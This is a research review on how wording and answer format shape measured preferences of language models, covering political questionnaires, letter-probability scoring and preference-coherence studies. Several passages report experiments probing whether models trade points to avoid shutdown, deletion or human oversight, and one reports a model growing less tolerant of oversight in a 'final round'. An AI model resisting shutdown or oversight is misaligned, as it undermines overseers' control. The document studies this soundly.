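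*Do LLMs Have Desires?* concludes that choices between pairs don't reveal the kind of desires that motivate people, and that the more disturbing preferences found this way are probably not a safety concern. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. A doctor may like some patients more than others and still treat them all equally well, and developers presumably want a model to write a good essay whoever the sponsor is. But a preference could still do harm if the model gets to choose, because an agent that decides which requests to handle first could favour some people over others while working equally hard on each.

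When a user has asked for something specific, though, a model's stated concerns may not even affect its choices. *Would Your AI Travel Agent Book a Bullfight?* tested ten models on 13 booking tasks in which avoiding harm to animals meant rejecting the option that best fitted the request. Choosing at random would have avoided the harm 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models between 18% and 47%. When asked directly, the models could identify the problem with bullfighting. They may have been putting the customer's wishes first when booking, much as Mythos Preview did when it wrote corporate text on request.

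None of this directly tests whether a model works harder at activities it prefers. That would be difficult to test, because a model that writes better poems than spreadsheets may be more skilled at poems without liking them more. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* adds that when a model says how much it likes a task, it may be predicting how well it will do. A fairer test would keep the work the same and vary what follows it. Researchers could ask a model for a report on something dull, promise it either a favourite activity or one it usually avoids in return for good work, and compare the reports.

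## Do opinion and value questionnaires show the same effect?

Opinion and value questionnaires mostly show the same effect. Models usually keep the same broad leanings across versions of a questionnaire, but the strength of those leanings and many individual answers change with the wording and answer format. These studies are relevant to activity preferences because the same models answer prompts of the same form: a question, some options and an instruction on how to reply. There are also many more of these studies than studies of activity preferences, and they compare a wider range of formats.

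### When nobody forces a model to choose

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) systematically compared models' answers when they were forced to pick an option with their answers when they were not. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by hand for a 2023 blog post. Röttger and colleagues used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire in which respondents agree or disagree, strongly or not, with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". There is no neutral option. The answers place respondents on one scale from left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models had pushed the models to pick an option. Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out and tested ten models, all from 2023.

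Most of the models no longer picked an option for most propositions. The small open model Zephyr and three of the four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 never picked one, and the fourth GPT version did so once. The Llama 2 models picked one for 6.5% to 45.2% of the propositions, and the highest rate, from a version of Mistral 7B, was 75.8%. In a sample of 100 replies without a valid choice, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, but only six were plain refusals. Sixty-three gave arguments for both sides, and 22 gave arguments for one side.

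The researchers then pressed the models to choose in four steps, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still hardly ever chose an option. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, and one version of Mistral 7B always did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt included threats. The models a study can describe therefore depend on how it presses them to answer.

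Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes sides only when forced, the side it takes doesn't justify conclusions about the model. That may be too strong. Someone who hates discussing politics may still vote the same way every time, and a model's forced answers may likewise be informative if they match what it does elsewhere.

Adding a neutral option can change a model's answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this by asking whether GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on the country, a question that Mazeika and colleagues had made well known. They compared 11 countries in pairs, in both directions. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

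Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences are largely constructed in response to the question. Their result is also compatible with a slight preference that only breaks ties. GPT-4o may also have learned that it should affirm the equal worth of lives, whereas no such norm covers poems and spreadsheets. The experiment would still be worth repeating with tasks. An opt-out is not a substitute for an option to rate two tasks as equally attractive, because it only lets a model avoid both.

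### Multiple choice against free text

Röttger and colleagues also had two of the models they tested, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, write about each proposition, for example in a blog post. They asked the models to take a clear stance. GPT-4 then classified each text, and its labels matched human labels at least 99% of the time. They used ten wordings in each format and set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the sampling noise.

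| Propositions, out of 62 | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory answers across ten multiple-choice wordings | 23 | 14 |
| Contradictory answers across ten free-text wordings | 13 | 10 |
| Mostly agreed in multiple choice, mostly disagreed in free text | 19 | 23 |
| Mostly disagreed in multiple choice, mostly agreed in free text | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows count a proposition as contradictory if even one wording in ten produced the opposite answer. Such a proposition has between one and five minority answers out of ten, so GPT-3.5's flip rate in multiple choice was between 4% and 19%. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

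The last two rows suggest a bias in one direction. If free text had only made the answers less predictable, some of the 42 reversals should have gone the other way. On the questionnaire's scales, the reversals mostly moved both models towards the right and towards libertarianism. A general tendency to disagree could cause this shift without any change of ideology, because the phrasing of each proposition determines which way disagreement moves the score.

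Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, compared answers on a five-point scale with free-text answers from ten more recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They covered ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Three of the ten models then scored all the free-text answers. For the seven models with downloadable weights, scores from the two formats correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of matched cases.

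Scoring errors explain only part of the gap. The free-text scores correlated at 0.85 with human ratings. Even if scoring errors caused all of the disagreement with those ratings, correcting for them would raise the correlation between formats from 0.58 to only about 0.68. But some of the paired questions differed in more than their answer format, so 0.58 probably understates how well the formats agree.

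The same study changed politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", while keeping the policy question fixed. This is a change of framing rather than a paraphrase, since each term carries a judgement. The table shows how often it reversed the side that a model supported:

| Models | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% |
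| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% |

Nearly all of the 7.3% comes from GPT-6 Luna, which changed sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9%. In free text, Luna's rate can't have been above about 4%, because the average for the three models was 1.2%. So for at least one current model, whether a loaded term appears to matter depends on the answer format.

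However, when the researchers built a political assumption into the question, such as pressure on public services or the economic benefits of immigration, eight of the ten models shifted their answers further in free text. A model can also show few reversals because it hedges, since an answer in the middle has no side to change. The three scoring models disagreed most about the closed models' texts, placing them in the same category only 40% to 58% of the time, which would be consistent with frequent hedging.

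The way researchers combine such scores can by itself create a difference between formats. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian attitudes, puts the same statements to models in closed and open form, but counts an open answer as authoritarian only if three scoring models all agree. If each scorer independently recognised 90% of authoritarian answers, the rule would count only 73% of them. A model with the same views in both formats would then look less authoritarian in the open one.

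### Letter probabilities and written answers

Many questionnaire studies read off the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters instead of having it write a reply. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, used this method to put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models. All the models tended to favour the letter A. After the researchers averaged over the possible orders of the options, models without instruction training gave each option nearly the same probability, whatever the question.

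A model that spreads its answers evenly can seem to share a particular group's opinions. If one group divides 52 to 48 on a question and another divides 90 to 10, the model will seem to represent the first group, even though its answers don't depend on what the question asks. An even split is perhaps the best a program can do on questions about a person's sex or recent childbirth, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the same explanation fitted opinion surveys from earlier work.

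The letter with the highest probability may also differ from the answer the model would write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happens. With invented numbers, the mismatch arises like this:

1. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. "Sure" gets 90%, C gets 4%, A gets 3% and B gets 1%.
2. The researcher ignores everything except the letters and rescales them to add up to 100%. C now has 50%, A has 37.5% and B has 12.5%, so the researcher records C.
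3. If the model writes a reply, it will probably begin with "Sure". It then computes new probabilities that take this word into account, and may continue with "I would choose A" or decline to answer.

The recorded answer, C, is what the model would output if its response began with a bare letter, which happens only 8% of the time in this example.

On 414 opinion questions, the option letter with the highest probability differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% of the time for the largest. Refusals caused many of these mismatches, but far from all. Telling the models to begin with a letter usually reduced mismatches, but showing them a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" increased them. After seeing that sample, the largest Llama 2 model gave C the highest probability about 85% of the time, even though the researchers shuffled the options.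 Its written answers were spread much more evenly.

In five of the six models, written answers also changed less when the order of the options changed. Some of that stability may come from refusals, because a model that refuses in every order counts as perfectly consistent. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), again found written answers more robust, except in a model whose letter choices already matched its written answers. However, according to *GYROval*, Shen and colleagues gave the World Values Survey to ten models and found that answers were volatile with every scoring method, though least volatile with one based on the probability of the whole answer.

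Measuring activity preferences by reading off the most probable option avoids sampling noise, but it works only if the model would start its reply with that option. The problem doesn't arise in Anthropic's tournaments, where the model carries out the task it picks.

### A high correlation and a finding that disappears

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri gave the Political Compass Test to five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. They presented its 62 propositions in English, Spanish and French, four times each. To avoid choosing the new wording themselves, they reworded the propositions by having software translate them into German and back, which changed 53 of the English ones. For each model and language, the correlation between answers to the original and reworded propositions was between 0.79 and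 0.97.

With the original wording, GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 units further to the right on the economic scale in Spanish than in English. With the reworded propositions, the difference was −0.03. GPT-4o showed almost no difference between the languages with the original wording (−0.06), but scored 1.9 units further to the left in Spanish with the reworded propositions.

The correlations can be high despite these changes because shifting all answers equally doesn't affect a correlation. The economic score is the sum of the points for 18 propositions divided by eight, so moving every answer by one point in the same direction moves the score by 2.25 units.

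Much of the change in the gap between Spanish and English seems to come from the English scores. In English, rewording moved four of the five models to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 units. The gap shifted to the left in four models, by 0.9 to 2.2 units, as expected if mainly the English scores had moved. Random variation is unlikely to explain the shift in GPT-3.5, whose gap had a standard deviation of about 1 unit between individual runs, before the researchers averaged four of them. However, they collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so a change in how the provider ran the model could have contributed.

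The models' general position stayed the same through all these changes. With the original questionnaires, all five models were on the left in every language, and 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language were libertarian. Comparisons between models were less stable. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models on each scale, although some of those pairs had nearly equal scores to begin with. GPT-3.5's shift to the right in Spanish was also absent when Levy Yeyati and colleagues used a different political test.

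### Why some studies find stable values

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked GPT-4o and several open models 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They found the answers relatively consistent across paraphrases, four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. By contrast, Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and four other leading models of the time and called the models' preferences erratic.

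Part of the disagreement comes from what the shifts are compared with. Khan and colleagues gave the models 180 survey questions and reversed the answer scale, or asked for the answer's number instead of its text. They compared the resulting shifts with 0.114, the standard deviation between countries on a scale from 0 to 1. On a question with four options, one step is 0.333. If about a third of the answers move one step in the same direction, the average shifts by as much as countries typically differ, even though the other answers stay the same. One could fairly call such a model consistent but useless for comparing cultures.

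Measured consistency also depends on which questions are asked. Moore and colleagues found more consistency on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on euthanasia. A questionnaire with many uncontroversial topics will therefore produce a high average consistency, much as a list with many harmful tasks can produce a high correlation between wordings.

Other studies first screen models for robustness. Weeber and colleagues screened 15 models and analysed only the six multilingual ones that met their criteria. They found very few differences between answers in five European languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues contrast this result with their own, but it describes models selected partly for giving stable answers.

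Finally, coarse measures are more likely to stay stable. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Rozado in which models' political leanings kept their direction across different tests. This is compatible with GPT-3.5 contradicting itself on 23 of 62 propositions, because its overall score stayed in the same quarter of the political map. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that reordering the options had a large effect on three small open models, but each model's general pattern of answers was fairly steady between closed and open questions.

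Unlike these comparisons, a training experiment in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows where a stable leaning comes from. The researchers took US survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. One language model wrote 25 variants of each question, and another filtered out those that changed the meaning. The researchers then trained three open models on the variants, taking between 0% and 100% of the answers from one group, and tested the models on the original wording.

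The models learned the leaning and usually exaggerated it. If 70% of the training answers came from Democrats, the trained model typically sided with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions where it agreed with either group. The leaning also appeared, more weakly, on questions outside the training set, so training can give a model a tendency that carries over to wordings it has never seen. When the models reasoned before answering, their leanings matched the training mixture more closely, so a format that allows reasoning can change the strength of a preference without changing its direction.

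Two models with similar leanings could also differ in how easily they could be made to switch answers, and their questionnaire scores would not have revealed this. Liu and colleagues told versions of Llama 3.1 8B to disregard earlier instructions and pick the other group's answer. Some of these models leaned towards Democrats after two stages of training. Those that had been neutral after the first stage switched 39% of the time, compared with 14% for those that had leaned towards Democrats from the start.

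### What carries over to activities

The gap between forced and unforced answers should be smaller for ordinary tasks than for political questions. In the political studies, the gap came largely from models trained not to share opinions, and few models avoid choosing between ordinary tasks such as writing a poem and making a spreadsheet. The gap should reappear for harmful tasks on the list, because models that could answer freely refused to choose between two bad tasks.

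The one-sided drift from agreement to disagreement has no direct counterpart in choices between two tasks, because the model isn't asked to agree with anything. The corresponding risk is position bias. Rating tasks one at a time would avoid that bias but could give different results. When Khan and colleagues had models judge versions of a cover letter, the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions differed significantly depending on whether they compared two letters or rated each separately.

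The vanishing language gap carries over fairly directly to task choices. A rewording could shift all the tasks equally relative to the opt-out without lowering the correlation, so any claim that a model prefers most tasks to doing nothing should be tested separately with reworded questions. Translating the prompts into another language and back would be an easy way to get rewordings that nobody has hand-picked.

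Models also infer the user's views from political words and adapt to them. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, stating that the user was liberal rather than conservative shifted Claude Haiku 5.5's answers by 0.61 points on the five-point scale and GPT-6 Luna's by 0.68. A prompt from a "model welfare team" may well signal the user's views too, unlike a bare choice between two tasks.

The largest difference is that in many activity experiments the model has to do the task it picks, while a political answer doesn't commit it to doing anything. Questionnaire results therefore apply most closely to hypothetical choices, such as those Anthropic offered Claude about its own circumstances.

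## How much of a measured preference comes from the model and how much from the test?

Two well-known studies of model preferences reach almost opposite conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues report that language models have coherent preferences, and that larger models have more coherent ones. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the combinations of model and topic it tested, and no trade-off in 54.2%.

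The studies used different models, outcomes and tests, so any of these could explain the disagreement. A later study kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the test. Most of the differences between models changed with the test, although this result leaves out the preferences all the models share.

### Two definitions of coherence

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world. They counted a model as more coherent if it chose decisively, if its preferences were rarely circular (A over B, B over C and C over A), and if a single utility for each state predicted its choices on pairs that weren't used to fit the utilities. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were circular, compared with 25% for random choices.

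Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether a model gives up points to avoid something. In their game, the model picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is told that its goal is to maximise points. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also has a consequence with a strength from 0 to 10, such as a period of shutdown, a chance of deletion or more human oversight. In the sixth, picking 2 earns free time. They ran each version on eight models, 50 times at each of the 11 strengths. They counted a model as coherent only if its choices changed substantially as the strength rose, and always in the same direction. Five of the 48 combinations of model and version met this standard.

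A model that takes the three points at every strength has a perfectly firm preference by the first definition and no trade-off by the second. This accounts for much of the 54.2%, because in 14 of those 26 combinations the answers didn't vary at all with strength. The goal given in the prompt is to maximise points, so a model that ignores the consequence may just be following instructions.

The rule about direction is also very strict. As the restriction on its capabilities grew, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved from one extreme to the other, but its result counted as "weak" because it included a reversal. Chance alone can cause such a reversal. Suppose a model's true probability of taking the points falls steadily from 100% at strength 0 to 0% at strength 10. With 50 runs at each strength, the observed share would rise at least once in more than half of experiments. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge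 that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

None of the eight models met the standard for free time. Three showed a weak trade-off and five showed none, including Claude Opus 4.1, which gave the same answers whether picking 2 earned no free time or the longest block. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, had favoured tasks such as "Do anything you like" in Anthropic's pairwise experiment. These results are compatible because Anthropic offered free choice instead of a set task, whereas choosing free time in the game meant giving up a point and working against the stated goal. Mikaelson and colleagues also had no way to deliver the free time.

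Mikaelson and colleagues made one change of wording, adding "This is the FINAL round of the game" to see whether models were only protecting their future points. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. GPT-4o became less tolerant of oversight, and the strength at which it was equally likely to take or give up the points fell from 7.34 to 3.82. GPT-5's response to capability restriction was no longer statistically significant, which they interpret as partial support for the strategic explanation. But they ran this version only 10 times per strength. Even if the effect had not changed, the smaller sample would have raised the p-value to about 0.06, so the loss of significance is weak evidence for that explanation.

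### The same model can pass one test and fail another

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested Mazeika and colleagues' claim more directly. They took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote seven versions of each from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. GPT-5.4 did so across all seven versions in 41.3% of cases, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in 54.1%. Reasoning before answering raised these figures to 58.6% and 74.3%, but the larger model was still less coherent than the smaller one.

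GPT-5.4 Mini looks very coherent by the other definition. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted 94.3% of its choices on pairs not used in the fitting. The two studies used different outcomes, but both results could hold even for the same outcomes. A utility scale predicts most choices correctly if it puts widely separated outcomes in the right order. Ajayi and colleagues looked for a single reversal among seven versions of one outcome, and a model may value some of those versions almost equally.

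Ajayi and colleagues left out the categories for books, films, games, jobs and work activities because they could not clearly order such items from worse to better. Their test therefore doesn't measure how coherent models are about activities.

### One set of outcomes, five instruments

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five instruments to ask eight models about the same 15 outcomes. The outcomes included shutdown, deletion of the model's weights, human oversight, memory between conversations, engaging work, repetitive work, criticism and free time. Hung worked alone during a research sprint in August 2026 and collected the answers in 102 minutes.

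| Instrument | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks which of two described states it prefers | Utility fitted to the choices |
| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two states it is about to pick | Utility fitted to the predictions |
| Numerical ramp | Plays the points game, with strength given as a number | Strength at which it stops taking the points |
| Verbal ramp | Plays the points game, with strength given in words | Strength at which it stops taking the points |
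| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome it would trade for another | Logarithm of the rate |

The forced choice uses wording from Mazeika and colleagues, and the numerical ramp uses wording from Mikaelson and colleagues. The verbal ramp comes from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the points game. According to Mikaelson and colleagues, that study found that GPT-4o gave up points to avoid pain when the prompt expressed the pain's intensity as a number, but not when it used words. Some models treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, perhaps because of the word "extremely".

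Hung repeated every combination of model, instrument and outcome five times. Because strengths and trading rates have different units, Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to have the same average and spread. This removes any general tendency to accept or refuse everything and leaves a profile of which outcomes the model accepts more readily than others on that instrument.

### Dividing up the variation

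Hung then used generalisability theory, a method from psychological testing that divides the variation among scores according to its source. The main analysis covers five models because the other three left gaps in the data. The examples in this table are invented:

| Source of variation | Example | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | All models accept free time more readily than deletion, whatever the instrument | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
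| Outcome and instrument | All models accept shutdown more readily in the points game than in forced choices | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Outcome and model | One model accepts oversight more readily than the others, whatever the instrument | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Outcome, model and instrument | One model accepts oversight more readily than the others, but only in the points game | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Repeats | The same model gives a different answer to the same prompt | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

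The third and fourth rows contain everything that distinguishes one model's profile from another's. The share of this that changes with the instrument is

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6%.

Noise would push this figure above zero even without any instrument effect, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed underlying profile across all five instruments. The simulated share averaged 27.8%, and 95% of the simulations fell below 36.5%. The real figure is far higher, and it stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung left out any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes whose strength is hard to express in words.

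The 87.6% attributed to the test is a share of the differences between models, not of a model's preferences as a whole. These differences make up about a fifth of all the variation. The five models mostly agreed, and their average profiles correlated at between 0.62 and 0.95. If every model preferred engaging work to deletion on every instrument, that preference would be very stable, but it would count only in the first row and would not affect the 87.6%.

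The same variances can be used to estimate how far one model's whole ranking depends on the instrument. The first and third rows add up to 0.2162 for the part that stays the same, and the second and fourth add up to 0.5087 for the part that changes. By this measure, about 70% of the variation that isn't noise depends on the instrument. That is still a large share, but it leaves more room for real preferences than 87.6% suggests.

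### Why more instruments help more than more repeats

The generalisability coefficient estimates how much of a measured profile would recur with new instruments and new repeats. Hung's version concerns what is distinctive about a model:

G = s / (s + c/I + e/(I × R)),

where s is the stable difference between models (0.0279), c is the difference that changes with the instrument (0.1963), e is the noise between repeats (0.3279), I is the number of instruments and R is the number of repeats on each. With five instruments and five repeats,

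G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131) = 0.35.

With one instrument and one repeat, G is 0.0279/0.5521, or 0.05.

Adding repeats reduces only the last term, whereas adding instruments reduces the last two. Doubling the repeats from five to ten raises G from 0.35 to 0.38, but doubling the instruments instead raises it to 0.52. With five instruments, no number of repeats could raise G above 0.42, because the effect of having chosen those five would remain. By the same formula, reaching a G of 0.80, a common standard for tests used to make decisions about individuals, would take about 38 instruments with five repeats each.

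Replacing s with 0.2162 and c with 0.5087 gives the coefficient for a model's whole ranking, including what it shares with other models:

| Design | Distinctive part | Whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 instrument, 1 repeat | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 1 instrument, 25 repeats | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 5 instruments, 5 repeats | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 25 instruments, 1 repeat | 0.57 | 0.87 |

The last three designs all produce 25 scores per outcome, but spreading them over more instruments makes the result much more dependable. About 11 instruments with five repeats would be enough to reach 0.80 for the whole ranking. Hung writes that a study with one instrument reproduces about a twentieth of the variance in the profile it reports. That figure is correct for how a model differs from the others, but the figure for the full ranking is closer to a fifth.

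*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines fifteen choice tests to estimate one set of preferences, such as concern for others or the environment, while allowing for occasional careless answers. This method assumes that the same preferences underlie the choices in every test, so anyone applying it to activities would first need to check that the tests agree.

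### Work, criticism and free time

Hung also calculated a coefficient for each outcome separately. Four of the 15 are close to activities:

| Outcome | Stable difference between models | Difference that changes with the instrument | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.769 |
| Engaging work | 0.042 | 0.068 | 0.624 |
| Repetitive work | 0.038 | 0.157 | 0.460 |
| Free time | 0.013 | 0.072 | 0.382 |

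Human oversight had the highest coefficient, 0.894, and was the only outcome above 0.80. Four outcomes scored zero: deletion of weights, loss of computing power, memory between conversations and the ability to leave a distressing conversation. Engaging work is therefore one of the better-measured outcomes, although it falls short of 0.70, the usual standard for research. These coefficients assume five instruments and five repeats. With one of each, they would be about 0.10 for engaging work, 0.07 for repetitive work and 0.05 for free time.

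The coefficient is low for repetitive work and for free time, but for different reasons. The models differ about as much on repetitive work as on engaging work, but their differences on repetitive work depend more on the instrument. On free time, the models hardly differ. They might all like it or all be indifferent to it, and the coefficient would be low either way because it measures only how well the instruments distinguish the models. With only five models, one unusual model could also change these figures considerably.

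All four outcomes are hypothetical, because the model reads about engaging or repetitive work but never does any. Hung planned a test that would place the choice inside a behavioural task, as Tagliabue and Dung did with their rooms of letters, but did not build it during the sprint.

### Which models answer at all

The instrument also affects whether a model gives a usable answer. On the verbal ramp, 92.3% of answers were usable, compared with 71.9% on the exchange-rate questions, where 8.6% were refusals. The share of usable answers varied even more between models. GPT-5.6 Sol always gave a usable answer, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 gave one 63.3% of the time and refused 18.4% of the time. Hermes 3.1, an open model, gave one only 37.1% of the time, mostly because its answers were malformed or ran past the length limit.

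Hung's method needs a score for every combination, so the main analysis excludes Claude, Hermes and Llama 3.1. Claude was excluded partly because of refusals and partly because it answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score, and identical answers give no ranking. A zero may reflect a real preference, for example that no amount of one outcome makes up for another, but the method can't use it.

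Dropping Claude may have affected the result. Its average profile correlated with those of the five remaining models at only 0.13 to 0.54, less than any two of them correlated with each other. If Claude had unusual preferences, dropping it removed some of the stable differences the analysis was meant to detect. But its profile may instead have been noisier because so many answers were missing.

Hung kept Gemini 3.1 Pro in the analysis even though it answered "zero" to 96% of the exchange-rate questions. Rescaling makes its few other answers vary as much as a full set of answers on another instrument, which could make noise look like an effect of the instrument. But this can't explain the main result, because the share stayed above 78% when Hung removed any one model or any one instrument.

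Many models decline to pick a side when the test allows it. In *Mind the Gap*, models chose the added answers "Equal" or "Depends" in 48.2% to 100% of stated-preference questions, depending on the model. The researchers left these answers out when they built rankings, so each ranking covers only the questions on which the model picked a side.

### Agreement within and between kinds of question

Hung's instruments agreed closely when their questions were nearly the same. Averaged over all eight models, the profiles from forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and those from the two ramps at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. With 15 outcomes, these last two figures are imprecise, but they are compatible with true correlations of only up to about 0.5 and 0.25 respectively, so strong agreement is unlikely in either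 case.

A scoring error could explain the negative figure. Hung wrote new wording for the favourable outcomes on the verbal ramp, and acknowledges that its scores might be reversed. A complete reversal is unlikely, because correcting it would make the correlation between the two ramps −0.86. A mistake that affected only a few outcomes is more plausible, but it would not explain why forced choice and the numerical ramp are unrelated.

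The ramps may rank outcomes differently from forced choice because their scales aren't comparable across outcomes. On the numerical ramp, a strength of 5 means a 50% chance of deletion in one question and a medium period of oversight in another. If a model stops taking the points at 3 for deletion and at 6 for oversight, it doesn't necessarily treat deletion as twice as bad, because the two scales are unrelated. Forced choice compares the two outcomes directly, so a model could answer both kinds of question sensibly and still produce different rankings.

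Answers to different kinds of question can agree better than this. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes an experiment by Ren and colleagues, who showed models transcripts of conversations as if the models had taken part in them. These included creative work, clerical tasks and attempts to make the model break its rules. The researchers asked each model which of two conversations had made it happier, and separately asked it to rate its happiness after each one from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the two measures correlated at 0.47 on average and agreed better in larger models. Both questions were about happiness and neither involved points, so they had more in common than forced choice and the points game.

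*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes agreement between several measures as one test of whether a claim about a model's welfare is justified. The test works only if the measures are different enough. Forced choice and self-prediction agree almost perfectly, but their agreement adds little support because a model can answer both by making the same choice.

Hung did not paraphrase the instruments, so the 87.6% describes the effect of changing the kind of question. A study that used five paraphrases of one forced choice would probably have found a much smaller share. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) calls agreement between differently worded versions of the same question parallel-forms reliability. Mazeika and colleagues tested this for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by changing the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels of their forced choices, and reported high correlations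 throughout. The outcomes in those choices ranged from receiving ten dollars to an asteroid impact, and the extremes probably raised the correlations, as harmful tasks do in a list of activities.

These results suggest that much of the original disagreement could come from the instruments. Hung planned to check this by applying the coherence test of Mikaelson and colleagues to the new answers, but did not finish the analysis. The raw answers are available, so someone else could calculate how many of the eight models look coherent in forced choices but incoherent in the points game on the same outcomes. To also separate wording from format, a new study would need several paraphrases of each instrument and would need to include ordinary tasks among the outcomes.

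## Why do wording and format change the choice?

There are at least six plausible explanations for why a model might change its choice when only the test changes. Several can apply at once, but they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| The options are nearly tied, so a small push decides | Choices reverse mostly between tasks with similar ratings |
| The new wording asks a different question | Changes follow the meaning of the new words, and plain paraphrases change little |
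| The model has habits about positions and answer formats | The same position or letter keeps winning when the tasks swap places |
| The wording evokes a different character, which then answers | Many answers change together, and the new answers fit one another |
| Refusal training removes some answers | Answers go missing on harmful or sensitive topics, in formats that allow a refusal |
| The model recognises a test | Answers move towards what the tester seems to want |

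### How well the explanations fit

Near ties account for much of the effect of option order, which is largest when the leading options have almost equal probabilities. But near ties can't explain why Claude Mythos Preview chose welfare measures so much more often when the prompt named Anthropic's welfare team. The model's flip rate was 8%, so its choices weren't close. Turning a 92% preference for one option into a 92% preference for the other requires a shift of about 850 Elo points.

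A change of meaning explains that case better, and also why the results for the "most helpful" version of the task question differed from those for the other versions. But it doesn't explain why two invitations with almost the same meaning led Llama-3.1-8B to produce something at very different rates, or why a request for a code block raised Claude Opus 4's score on a well-being questionnaire.

Position habits are easy to detect and can be strong. On everyday questions, six of the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested had a position bias of at least 200 Elo points, meaning at least a 76% chance of picking the favoured position when the questions are equally attractive. But these habits can't produce a ranking of tasks if every task appears equally often in each position.

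The questionnaire results fit a change of character fairly well, because each model's answers were mostly coherent within a version even though the totals differed between versions. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) show how far an explicit character can change task choices. They gave the open model Gemma-3-27B descriptions of six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a cruel man called Damien Kross, and measured each one's preferences over the same 6,000 tasks. Among the six characters and the default assistant, no two sets of ratings correlated above 0.51. The cruel character's ratings correlated with the default assistant's at −0.15.

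Ordinary rewording seems to have much less effect. Adding "You are a helpful assistant" hardly changed Gemma's ratings (a correlation of 0.975 on 200 tasks), and Mythos Preview gave broadly similar ratings for most versions of the task question. Rewording might still change the model's character in subtler ways, which one could test by checking whether a new wording has effects similar to those of a known character prompt.

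Refusal training removes some answers about harmful tasks, but it is a poor explanation for changed choices between harmless ones.

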